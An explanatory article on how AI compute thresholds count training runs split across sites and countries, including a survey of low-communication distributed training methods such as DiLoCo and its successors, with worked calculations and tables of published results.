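# Splitting an AI training run across sites and countries, and how compute thresholds could count the parts

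## What is a compute threshold, and what does it mean to split a training run?

A compute threshold is an amount of computing at which a legal duty or prohibition begins. In artificial intelligence (AI), such thresholds mostly concern training, the long calculation that produces a model. A developer that uses more than the set amount to train a model may have to notify a regulator, test the model for dangers and report serious incidents. Until recently, developers did the whole calculation in one data centre, on chips joined by very fast cables. Some now use a split run, which spreads the training of a single model over several sites that may be far apart and could be in different countries. This raises the question of which parts of the run count towards the threshold.

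### Training, and two ways to count it

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a very long list of numbers (its parameters) and a fixed procedure for combining them with a text to predict what comes next. The text is divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When training starts, the parameters are random and the predictions are useless. The computer runs a batch of text through the model, measures how wrong the predictions were, works out which direction to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, and adjusts them all slightly. It repeats this with new batches for trillions of tokens. These calculations consist of adding and multiplying numbers in floating-point format, the usual way for a computer to store decimals. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number used to train a model is its training compute.

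A chip's speed, measured in FLOP per second, is different from the total compute spent on a task. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare that total to the distance a car has travelled. Some thresholds limit the total, while others in effect limit how fast the hardware can compute, which is like limiting the size of the car's engine.

Outsiders can estimate training compute from the model or from the machines. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, describe both methods. The first is

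training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token of training. Running a token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working back from the error to the corrections takes about four more. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count. The formula also ignores some work that grows with the length of the texts, but this is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 from the short formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%.

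The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation.

Peak speed is the chip's maximum speed as stated by its maker. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. It is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. For example, Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP a second. If 10,000 H100s run for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, at 40% utilisation, they perform 10^4 × (7.8 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4, or about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. People also state the capacity of a data centre in H100-equivalents, whatever chips it contains.

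The two methods give similar results. Across 23 models where both could be used, Erben and colleagues found that the estimates differed by an average factor of 1.4, which matters little when thresholds are a factor of ten apart. The parameter formula can be used before training begins, but it requires details of design and data that companies prefer to keep private. The hardware formula uses chip counts and running times, which a cloud provider could partly confirm. Splitting a run across sites doesn't change the parameter calculation, but anyone using the hardware formula has to collect the figures from every site and add them up.

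### Why lawmakers count computing, and what the count misses

Legislators would like to regulate dangerous capability, but nobody can measure that in a model that does not exist yet, so training compute serves as a stand-in. For a decade, models trained with more compute have predicted text better, so regularly that researchers speak of scaling laws. Pistillo and colleagues add that no one can train a model without compute, and that a developer can estimate the amount in advance and an outsider can check it afterwards. They also note that because the amounts in question cost millions of dollars, a high threshold does not affect universities and small firms.

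Training compute is still a crude measure of danger. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability each year, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Further training after the main run can also improve a model a great deal with little compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek used only about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on this later stage, according to a figure cited by Erben and colleagues, and obtained a disproportionate gain in reasoning. Some recent models also use a lot of compute while answering, which does not count as training. Nor does a larger training run always produce a much better model. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, but assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

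People can also disagree about which calculations to count. Erben and colleagues would count every calculation that directly changes the final model's parameters and leave out abandoned experiments. They would also leave out the calculations behind most text that other models generated for training, although the preamble of the European Union's AI Act lists generating such text among the activities that raise a model's capabilities. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that a threshold should serve as a filter for deciding which models to examine more closely, and the weaknesses above make a larger role hard to defend.

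### The thresholds beside the models

The AI Act's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses 10^26, as did an earlier California bill (vetoed in 2024) and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked on taking office. One proposal for an international treaty would set the threshold at 10^24.

The best-known source for the models themselves is Epoch AI, a non-profit that keeps databases of training compute. Its undated overview lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) gives a newer and larger figure, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without naming who estimated it.

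| Training compute (FLOP) | Threshold or model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Threshold in one treaty proposal | Proposal |
| 10^25 | Threshold in the EU | Law |
| 2.1 × 10^25 | GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | Estimate in Internazionale |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | Calculation by Erben and colleagues from published details |
| 10^26 | Threshold in California | Law |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025) | Estimate by Epoch AI, marked "Speculative" |
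| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | Estimate by Epoch AI |
| Nearly 10^27 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | Estimate in Internazionale |

Only the Llama figure rests on details that the developer published. Epoch AI thinks the figure for Claude Opus 4 is likely between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. California's threshold of 10^26 falls within that range, so the public cannot tell whether the model is above it. Figures for old models are not much more certain. For GPT-2, from 2019, Internazionale gives 5 × 10^21, and Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* gives less than half that. Anthropic and Google have given no figures for their newest models, so the only ones available are outsiders' guesses.

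Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, a rate at which the largest run grows tenfold in about 17 months. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 FLOP and projected about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Erben and colleagues, who expected regulators to run short of staff, advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26. The lower the threshold, the more pieces a developer would have to split a run into to keep each one below it. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take ten pieces under California's threshold, a hundred under the EU's and a thousand under the treaty proposal's.

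### Two kinds of threshold

Whether splitting a run helps a developer stay below a threshold depends on what the threshold measures. All the figures so far are for model-based thresholds, which count the total compute that went into one model, wherever the chips were. A cluster-based threshold measures the capacity of one group of connected chips, whatever the owner does with them.

Suppose a country has one rule of each sort. A developer must report any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the owner of any cluster above 5,000 H100-equivalents must register it. The run worked out earlier, with 10,000 chips for 90 days, uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP and triggers both rules. If the developer instead splits the run across four sites with 2,500 chips each, no site reaches 5,000, so nobody has to register a cluster. The developer must still report the model, because training it still takes 3 × 10^25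 FLOP, or rather more if the sites lose efficiency by working apart. A single site with 2,500 chips could also reach 3 × 10^25 FLOP without having to register, by running for 360 days. Runs that long are rare, though. Erben and colleagues write that runs usually last two to four months, and they doubt that any will exceed a year.

An advantage of cluster-based rules is that a cluster is a physical thing that draws power and occupies a site before any training starts, and an authority can register it without learning what its owner trains. The total compute used to train a model exists only in records. If four cloud companies each rent out one of the four sites, each sees about 8 × 10^24 FLOP of work, which is below the European threshold. Unless the developer reports the total, someone has to find out that the four jobs trained one model.

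It is also not always obvious what counts as one model. If a developer trains several models separately from a common base and then averages them into one, Erben and colleagues would count the base once and add the separate work on each model. If a developer joins ten finished models of 10^25 FLOP each into a mixture of experts, they would count only the largest, giving 10^25 FLOP rather than 10^26. They argue that joining models exploits existing abilities more than it creates new ones. They concede that this rule could let developers hide compute, and suggest that regulators change it if any do. A model-based threshold therefore withstands splitting in the simple case, but its strength depends on the counting rules.

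### Ways of splitting, and reasons for it

A developer can divide a run among sites that work at the same time. Each site (or group of sites) trains a full copy of the model, called a replica, on its own share of the text, and the sites combine their results at intervals. How well this works depends on how much data the sites have to exchange.

Several organisations may also share a run, each supplying some of the chips. If twenty universities contribute 10^24 FLOP each, the run uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP in total. It is unclear who must report the run to the regulator, since none of the universities did a large amount of computation on its own.

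The parts can also run one after another. One site trains the model for a month and passes the parameters to a second site, perhaps run by another company, which continues the training. This requires no special method or fast connection. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up about 140 gigabytes, which have to be sent only once. Training this way is slower than using both sites at once, because the second site cannot start until the first has stopped. The legal difficulty is deciding whether the later stage continues the old model or makes a new one. In its own statistics, Epoch AI treats DeepSeek's R1 and V3, the model R1 was developed from, as one model. A regulator that treated them as two might restart the compute count for R1. A developer can combine all three kinds of split in one project.

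Policy writers often use "distributed" and "decentralised" interchangeably for split training runs. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, propose separate meanings. In their sense, distributed training runs across physically distant pools of computing under a central entity, as when OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in several data centres. (Engineers have long used the word for any training on more than one chip, which today covers every large model.) Decentralised training uses computing contributed by a community, without a central coordinating entity. Their example is INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect trained with contributors on different continents. They report that no project had yet become fully decentralised, so this second definition describes an aim more than a fact. One server may still merge everybody's results, or one company may still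 tell each participant what to do. Whoever coordinates the run is the natural party to hold to a model-based threshold, and the less central control a project has, the harder it is to find such a coordinator.

Compute structuring means dividing computing work so that each part stays below a threshold. Kryś and colleagues describe a developer who splits one run among different cloud providers to avoid oversight. They judge that newer training methods make this much more feasible than before, but say they do not know how likely anyone is to try it.

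Most reasons for splitting a run have nothing to do with the law, and the main one is electricity. The largest runs in 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, according to figures collected by Kryś and colleagues, or about as much as 80,000 households. Forecasts for 2030 reach 5 gigawatts or more. The largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI has about 1.1 gigawatts, so a 5-gigawatt run would need the power of four or five of them, and few grids can deliver that much at one site. Limits on training time are another reason. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI notes that if runs cannot get much longer, developers may turn to more chips, including chips in more clusters. Other developers want to train on data that its owners will not hand over or that is not allowed to leave a country. The volunteers behind decentralised projects mostly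 want models that do not belong to a handful of large companies.

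## How can sites joined by slow connections train one model?

Large training runs divide the work among many chips, most simply through data parallelism. Each replica, or copy of the model, processes a different part of the batch and computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives the direction and strength of the correction. The replicas exchange their gradients, average them and all make the same change, so replicas that started out identical stay identical. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one machine had processed the whole batch.

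Nothing in this procedure requires the replicas to share a building. The obstacle is the amount of data they exchange. Take the earlier example of a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text, and suppose that two sites with 5,000 H100s each train it together. At 16 bits per number, one gradient takes up

70 × 10^9 × 16 = 1.12 × 10^12 bits.

A connection of 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) carries that in about 11 seconds. A connection of 1 Gbit/s, which many households can now buy, needs about 19 minutes. Both sites can send at once, so this is also the time for a complete exchange. (With more than two sites, the usual procedure makes each of them send up to twice as much.)

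Computing the gradient takes far less time than exchanging it. If each batch has 15 million tokens, a step requires 6.3 × 10^18 FLOP, which 10,000 chips at 40% utilisation perform in 1.6 seconds. Over the run's million steps, the computing takes 18 days, but the exchanges take 130 days at 100 Gbit/s and 35 years at 1 Gbit/s. Inside a data centre the problem is manageable, because every chip has its own fast links and thousands of links carry pieces of the gradient at the same time. Engineers also send the first pieces while the chips are still computing the rest, but this saves at most 1.6 seconds of the 19 minutes that each exchange takes at 1 Gbit/s.

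### Averaging only now and then

A developer could reduce the number of gradient exchanges by using larger batches, since the run would then take fewer steps. Beyond a certain size, though, larger batches give worse results. Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, analysed keeping the batch size the same and exchanging less often instead.

SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, the basic training procedure. Each step moves the parameters x a small distance η against the gradient g:

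x ← x − ηg.

SGD is stochastic because g is a noisy estimate of the gradient, computed from a random sample of the data. In local SGD, several workers start from the same parameters x and each takes H steps on its own. They then average their parameters and continue from the average. If H is 1, this is ordinary data parallelism. If H equals the number of steps in the whole run, the workers train separately and average once at the end.

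It is easy to show, at least for simple problems, that the average of several workers is no worse than a typical one of them. A developer who pays for ten workers wants more than that, namely to finish about ten times as fast. In data parallelism the speed-up comes from noise cancelling out: the average of K noisy gradients has only 1/K of the variance of one. Stich showed that the same thing happens in local SGD as long as the workers stay close together, because gradients computed at nearly the same point are nearly interchangeable. The workers drift apart between averagings, and Stich's upper limit on the mean squared distance from their average is

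4η²G²H²,

where G measures how large the gradients get. If H doubles, this limit quadruples, so there is a point beyond which waiting longer spoils the result.

For a run of T steps on K workers, each processing b examples per step, Stich proved that local SGD keeps the full speed-up if the interval H is at most on the order of √(T/(Kb)). Longer runs allow longer intervals, and more workers require shorter ones. But the proof holds only for strongly convex problems, in which the error forms a smooth bowl with a single lowest point. The error of a neural network has a far more complicated shape, and for such problems Stich cites a stricter limit, with H on the order of T^(1/4) / K^(3/4). With a million steps, four workers and one example at a time, the limit is 500 in the bowl-shaped case and 11 in the general case, though constants left out here could change both figures considerably. Theory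 therefore offers little support for intervals of hundreds of steps when training a language model, and the evidence for them comes from experiments.

### DiLoCo

The best-known of these experiments come from Google DeepMind. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) adapted federated averaging, a form of local SGD that other researchers introduced in 2017 to train models on mobile phones without collecting users' data. DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, has two levels of optimisation. The inner level runs continuously at each site, and the outer level runs only when the sites exchange results. If M sites all start with the same parameters θ, one round goes as follows.

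1. Each site m makes H ordinary training steps on its own share of the text and arrives at new parameters θ_m. For these inner steps it uses AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, which adjusts the size of the change for each parameter according to its recent gradients.
2. Each site subtracts the new parameters from the old ones: Δ_m = θ − θ_m. The result is the pseudo-gradient, also called the outer gradient.
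3. The sites exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them: Δ = (Δ_1 + … + Δ_M) / M.
4. The outer optimiser treats Δ as if it were a real gradient and changes the old parameters: v ← βv + Δ, and then θ ← θ − α(Δ + βv).
5. Every site replaces its own parameters with the new θ and begins the next round.

Step 2 subtracts the new parameters from the old ones because a gradient points towards greater error and an optimiser moves the opposite way. In step 4, v is a running total of past pseudo-gradients, each of which has its weight multiplied by β every round. This method, called Nesterov momentum, speeds up changes that the sites keep making in the same direction and damps those that go back and forth. If β is 0 and α is 1, step 4 gives the average of the sites' parameters, as in local SGD.

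Suppose a parameter starts at 2.00, and after H steps one site has moved it to 1.90 and another to 1.94. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Plain averaging would set the parameter to 1.92. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.9, the values in the 2023 paper, the first outer step moves it by 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.9 × 0.08) = 0.106, to about 1.89, which is further than either site moved it. If the average is 0.08 again in the next round, the parameter moves by 0.152.

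A central server can do the averaging in step 3, or the sites can exchange the numbers among themselves. Either way, all the sites must follow the same schedule and use the same settings, so somebody has to choose them. Each site also needs more memory than in ordinary training. AdamW stores three numbers per parameter (the parameter itself and two running averages), and DiLoCo adds the old parameter and v, for a total of five.

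### The experiment of 2023

Douillard and colleagues trained models of 60, 150 and 400 million parameters on C4, a public collection of web text. In the main test, they first trained a 150-million-parameter model in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps. They then continued for 64,000 steps with eight workers that exchanged results every 500 steps, 128 times in all. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model's prediction of the next word is spread across. A lower perplexity is better.

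| Training after the first 24,000 steps | Relative time | Relative compute | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1 | 1 | 16.23 |
| Data parallelism, eight times the batch | 1 | 8 | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, eight workers, H = 500 | 1 | 8 | 15.02 |
| One worker, eight times as many steps | 8 | 8 | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did slightly better than data parallelism with the same amount of computing, although its workers exchanged 500 times less data. A single worker that made all the steps one after another (last row) did better still with the same amount of computing, but took eight times as long.

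At least part of DiLoCo's advantage over data parallelism may come from adding a second optimiser, which a developer could do without splitting the run. DiLoCo improved the result even with a single worker, and so no exchange between workers. The comparison may also favour DiLoCo because the researchers tuned the settings of its outer step but not those of ordinary training. The results therefore don't show that splitting a run improves the model.

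In other tests, perplexity was only 2.9% higher when the workers exchanged results every 1,000 steps than when they did so every 50. Perplexity rose by 2.1% when each worker's result had a 50% chance of getting lost in any round. It made little difference whether the workers all received similar texts or each received a different kind. Starting DiLoCo from random parameters, rather than after 24,000 steps of training at one site, also made little difference.

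These models were all very small. The largest had less than a hundredth of the parameters in the worked example, and Douillard and colleagues noted that the leading models of 2023 were about a thousand times larger than theirs. They also assumed that all workers run at the same speed.

### What the worked example saves

In the run with 70 billion parameters and a million steps, exchanging updates every 500 steps reduces the number of exchanges to 2,000. The sites can send even less data by using 4 bits for each number instead of 16, which did no harm in later experiments.

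| | Every step, 16 bits | Every 500 steps, 16 bits | Every 500 steps, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent by each site | 140 petabytes | 280 terabytes | 70 terabytes |
| Sending time at 100 Gbit/s | 130 days | 6 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Sending time at 1 Gbit/s | 35 years | 26 days | 6.5 days |

The two savings multiply to a factor of 2,000. At 1 Gbit/s, the sites would alternate between computing for 13 minutes and exchanging results for just under 5, so they would lose about a quarter of their time. If they could exchange results while they trained, they would need only about 0.36 Gbit/s on average. These figures assume that connections always run at full speed and that an interval of 500 steps between exchanges suits a model of this size. Later researchers have mostly chosen shorter intervals.

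### Streaming DiLoCo

In the original method, the connection is idle for several minutes and then carries the whole model at once while the chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) made three changes to this method.

They divided the model into fragments of a few layers each and synchronised them in turn. With two fragments and H = 100, for example, the sites exchange the first fragment at steps 100, 200 and 300 and the second at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still goes 100 steps between exchanges, and the total data sent stays the same, but the connection carries only one fragment at a time. This also solves the memory problem, because the chips need the additional numbers only for the fragment being synchronised, and the rest can stay in the host computer's cheaper memory. For a model of 100 billion parameters, the extra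 memory on the chips falls from two-thirds to about 2%.

The sites also carry on training while a fragment is under way. The average comes back a few steps late, by which time the local parameters have moved on, so each site mixes the two:

new fragment = a × local fragment + (1 − a) × averaged fragment.

With a = 0, a site discards the changes it made to the fragment in the meantime, and with a = 0.5, it takes the average of its own version and the shared one. Delays of up to ten steps raised the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, by less than 0.2%. The paper recommends a delay of at most five steps, since longer delays save hardly any more time.

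Finally, they sent each number with 4 bits, one for the sign and three for the order of magnitude, without making the models worse. Storing numbers more coarsely in this way is called quantisation. The receiving site adds the numbers at full precision so that rounding errors do not build up in the sum.

Douillard and colleagues built a simulator to estimate the connection speed each method requires. The figures below show the speed, in Gbit/s, at which the chips would spend 95% of their time computing, with H = 100 for all the DiLoCo methods.

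| Method | 1 billion parameters | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 222 | 268 | 391 |
| DiLoCo | 23 | 34 | 49 |
| With fragments | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| With fragments, sending during training | 9.1 | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| The same with 4-bit numbers | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

In the last three rows, the larger model can use a slower connection because computing grows faster than communication. Multiplying two square tables of n by n numbers takes about n³ operations, but sending one table means sending only n² numbers. If n doubles, there is eight times as much to compute and four times as much to send. In the simulation, a step takes 0.1 seconds for the smallest model and 4.9 seconds for the largest, so a fragment has more time to arrive when the largest model is training. Mixture-of-experts models benefit less, because the sites must synchronise all the parameters although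 each token uses only a few of them. For DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, the required bandwidth in the simulation was about 4 Gbit/s, compared with 1,000 for data parallelism.

A simulator cannot show whether a model trained this way learns as well as one trained with data parallelism, so Douillard and colleagues also trained real models. A model with a billion parameters, trained on 25 billion tokens with two replicas, reached a loss of 2.66, against 2.67 for data parallelism. The replicas exchanged 1.10 terabytes instead of 441. With ten times as much text, both methods reached 2.45. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, reached 2.26, against 2.25 for data parallelism. These are good results, but all but a few smaller tests used only two replicas, and with four the loss was slightly higher.

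Others have applied the same ideas to bigger models. According to Import AI (2025), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, the developers of a variant called DiLoCoX report that it can train a model of 107 billion parameters over 1 Gbit/s connections, 357 times as fast as ordinary data parallelism. The speedup is so large mostly because ordinary data parallelism works badly over slow networks, and nobody would choose to use it there.

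### Sending only the numbers that matter

Quantising too coarsely raises the loss sharply. In experiments that Google published in 2026, going from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss by 0.09%, but going to 2 bits raised it by 32% and to a single bit by 83%. A developer who wants to send less data than 4-bit quantisation allows has to leave some numbers out, which is called sparsification. A common version, top-k, sends only the k largest numbers of the gradient or pseudo-gradient, along with their positions. In the worked example, sending 1% of the numbers at 4 bits each, plus 37 bits for the position of each, takes about 2.9 × 10^10 bits. That is a tenth of what the full list takes at 4 bits, and recording the positions more efficiently would reduce it further.

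Sparsification, or sending only some of the numbers, harms training when done naively. In Streaming DiLoCo, Douillard and colleagues tried several kinds and got clearly worse models than with low precision, especially when they chose at random which numbers to drop. If sites always send only the largest changes, a parameter that needs a small change every round may never get it. The usual fix is error feedback, in which each site keeps a record of what it did not send and adds it to the next round's numbers before choosing again. If a parameter needs a change of 0.01 each round and only changes above 0.05 get through, the unsent changes add up over several rounds until their total passes 0.05 and the site sends it.

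DeMo, which Peng and colleagues published in 2024, applies a similar idea to training that exchanges data at every step. It uses the cosine transform, which is also used in image compression, to pick out the fastest-changing components of the update. The sites exchange only those components, and each keeps the remainder for later. SparseLoCo, from 2025, adds top-k and error feedback to DiLoCo, so the sites exchange data rarely and send little each time.

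### Cutting the model itself into stages

Every method described so far requires each site (or closely linked group of sites) to hold a full copy of the model. A university with a few dozen chips may not be able to hold a very large one. Pipeline parallelism divides the model instead of the training text, so one site holds the first layers, the next site holds the following ones, and so on. Each batch passes through the sites in order, and the corrections travel back in reverse order. Developers cut the batch into small pieces and send them one after another so that several sites can work at the same time.

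The sites now send each other activations, the intermediate results for each token, instead of gradients for the whole model. If the layers pass on 8,192 numbers per token at 16 bits each, a batch of 15 million tokens comes to 2 × 10^12 bits in each direction. That is nearly twice the size of the gradient in the worked example, and the sites have to send it at every step. So splitting the model into stages does not by itself make a slow connection fast enough.

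Two methods try to make splitting a model's layers across sites practical over the internet. SWARM, published by Ryabinin and colleagues in 2023, takes advantage of the fact that computation grows faster than communication as layers get wider, so stages with wide layers spend a smaller share of their time sending data. It also redirects work around machines that slow down or drop out, which happens constantly with volunteers. Protocol Models, published by the start-up Pluralis Research in 2025, compresses the activations sent between sites by confining them to a smaller set of directions that all the sites know in advance. With either method, a participant can help train the model without ever having a complete copy of it.

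### When sites fail or run at different speeds

The versions of DiLoCo described above send little data, but the sites still work in lockstep, so if one breaks down or runs slowly, the others have to wait. With a large number of chips, something is nearly always broken. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) describes a system without the lockstep. Each learner trains a full replica of the model at its own pace. A central program, the syncer, holds the shared version and does the averaging and the outer step, which take so little work that ordinary processors are enough. When a fragment is due to be synchronized, the syncer collects it from the learners that are ready and sends the new version to all active learners, which keep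 training in the meantime. A learner that breaks down misses the round, gets a recent copy of the model when it recovers, and rejoins.

The designers had to decide how many learners the syncer should wait for. In their experiments the minimum was one. If the syncer always went ahead as soon as one learner was ready, though, it would mostly average a single learner with nobody. They therefore gave it a short grace period, using time in which the learners are busy anyway, to let others join the round. It then weights the contributions by

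weight = tokens × (tokens / steps).

Suppose two learners have both made 24 steps since the last exchange, but one has lost half its chips and processed half as much text. Its weight is a quarter of the other's.

The team also had to change how it averaged pseudo-gradients, because it found that those from different learners are nearly at right angles to one another. If M of them have equal length, their average is shorter than each by a factor of about √M, so with 16 learners the outer step would shrink to a quarter. The team instead averages the lengths and directions separately and then combines them.

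To test the system, the researchers trained real models on about a thousand chips and simulated the failures of a much larger cluster. They compared the system's goodput, the share of available computing time spent on useful steps, with that of elastic data parallelism, which can drop broken chips and continue with the rest after a pause.

| Simulated chips | Goodput, elastic data parallelism | Goodput, Decoupled DiLoCo with 8 learners |
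|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 88% | 98% |
| 1.2 million | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 40% | 80% |

Decoupled DiLoCo produced models about as good as those trained with elastic data parallelism. With 5 billion parameters, a trillion tokens and the failures of a system of 1.2 million chips, Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 69.8 on a set of language tests and elastic data parallelism 69.7. On tests with images, the scores were 58.6 and 59.4. Models of up to 9 billion parameters, trained without failures, were also about equal. The gap in goodput is less certain than these scores because it depends on the failure rate and numbers of chips the team assumed, and it is much smaller at 150,000 chips.

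Another test mixed two generations of Google's chips. The slowest learners ran 18% slower than the fastest, with some further variation in speed added on purpose. When the syncer waited for all eight learners, goodput was 84%. When it waited for only one and allowed no grace period, goodput rose to 100%, but the score on the image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. With the grace period, goodput stayed at 100% and the score recovered to 37.0. So the learners don't have to be alike, but the syncer has to combine several of them at a time.

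The number of learners can also change during a run. The team started with four and added up to twelve more when spare chips became available, as they might at night. The run took 62% of the original time, compared with 80% for data parallelism with the same extra chips. So a developer could begin a run at some sites and finish it at others.

In these experiments the sites exchanged every fragment once in 24 steps, far more often than in 2023. In the worked example, that would require a connection of about 7 Gbit/s with 4-bit numbers, twenty times as fast as exchanging every 500 steps would require. Companies can still obtain much faster connections than this between data centres. Google DeepMind (2026) reports training a model of 12 billion parameters in four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s.

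### Work since April 2026

*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) looks for a better way to combine the sites' results, because DiLoCo gets less out of the same compute as the number of sites or inner steps rises. It considers methods invented for merging finished models, some of which reduce interference between conflicting changes. These methods may not help, since the Decoupled DiLoCo Team had tried several and found none better than its own averaging. The team suspected that they suit models that have trained apart for a long time, whereas its learners exchange a fragment at almost every step.

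*Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026) deals with data centres that train a model and answer users' requests on the same equipment. An exchange between sites can slow down the answers, so the paper proposes a scheduler that uses measurements to decide whether to run each exchange now or postpone it.

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the sites' models differ, but keeps the differences small. It uses a gossip method, in which each site averages its numbers with a few others instead of with all of them, and information spreads through the network over several rounds. The sites mix their parameters from the previous round while they train, and pause only to mix the newest pseudo-gradients. In the paper's experiments, the chips spent much more of their time computing, failed connections disrupted training less, and the models learned about as well as with DiLoCo.

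## How much efficiency does a run lose when it is split?

A split run can lose efficiency because chips stand idle while sites exchange data, or because the model learns less from each operation. Idle time makes a run longer and more expensive, but it adds nothing to training compute because idle chips perform no operations. Sending data during training and using 4-bit numbers can remove most of this idle time. Weaker learning is harder to avoid, and it matters more for a compute threshold because the operations still count toward training compute but produce a worse model.

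### Up to eight replicas

The most detailed measurements come from Google. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compared DiLoCo with data parallelism at seven model sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using one, two, four and eight replicas. The replicas divided each batch equally and exchanged results every 30 steps. Every model trained on 20 tokens of text per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. The team then fitted curves to the results, used them to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters, and trained those models as a check.

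| Parameters | Loss with 2 replicas, against data parallelism | With 4 | With 8 | Compute needed with 8 replicas to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% | 2.2 times |
| 180 million | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% | 1.6 times |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% | 1.4 times |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% | 1.3 times |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | not trained | |
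| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not trained | |

The last column converts loss to compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP. In the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted for data parallelism, loss is proportional to N^(−0.0953), and so to compute^(−0.048). Lowering the loss by 1% therefore takes about 23% more compute. By the same conversion, the differences at 10 billion parameters are equivalent to 4% less compute with two replicas and 6% more with four.

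The penalty shrinks with every increase in size up to 2.4 billion parameters. The experiments suggest that it is small for a large model trained with a few replicas, but they don't show that it disappears. At 10 billion parameters, the model trained with four replicas was still 0.3% worse than the one trained with data parallelism. The fitted curves, if extended, cross the data-parallel curve at about 4 billion parameters for four replicas and about 10 billion for eight, which implies no penalty beyond those sizes. But all the 10-billion-parameter models had losses 3 to 4% above their curves, an error more than ten times as large as the 0.3% difference.

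### Why averaging loses part of the work

Replicas drift apart during a round because they train on different texts. Douillard and colleagues measured how closely the replicas' pseudo-gradients align, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions. The alignment was about 0.1 early in training, close to 0 for much of the run and about −0.1 at the end. Most of the change a replica makes in a round is therefore specific to its own texts. Averaging cancels much of the noise, but it also dilutes useful changes that only one replica has made.

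Averaging two replicas sometimes produces a model that is worse than either. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives the example of replicas that descend into parallel valleys of the loss, so that their average lies on the hill between them. Rahman suggests that large models suffer less because their replicas follow more similar paths. But Douillard and colleagues found less similarity in larger models, so it remains unclear why size helps.

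Drift over many steps is only part of the problem. Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, prevented it by averaging the replicas after every single step. A model of 178 million parameters, trained with AdamW on 64 replicas, still had a loss 9.6% above data parallelism, compared with 11.4% when the replicas averaged every 30 steps. (The comparison is not exact, because the single-step test also left out the outer momentum.)

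The cause is the order in which gradients are averaged and rescaled. In data parallelism, the chips average their gradients, and AdamW then divides the result by an estimate of the gradient's usual size. In DiLoCo, each replica does this division on its own gradient before any averaging. In the extreme case, the estimate depends only on the latest gradient, so the optimiser keeps only the sign. If two replicas then have gradients of 0.9 and −0.1 for some parameter, data parallelism averages them to 0.4 and takes a full step in the right direction. In DiLoCo, one replica steps by +1 and the other by −1, and these average to zero because the rescaling has removed the information that one gradient was nine times as large as the other.

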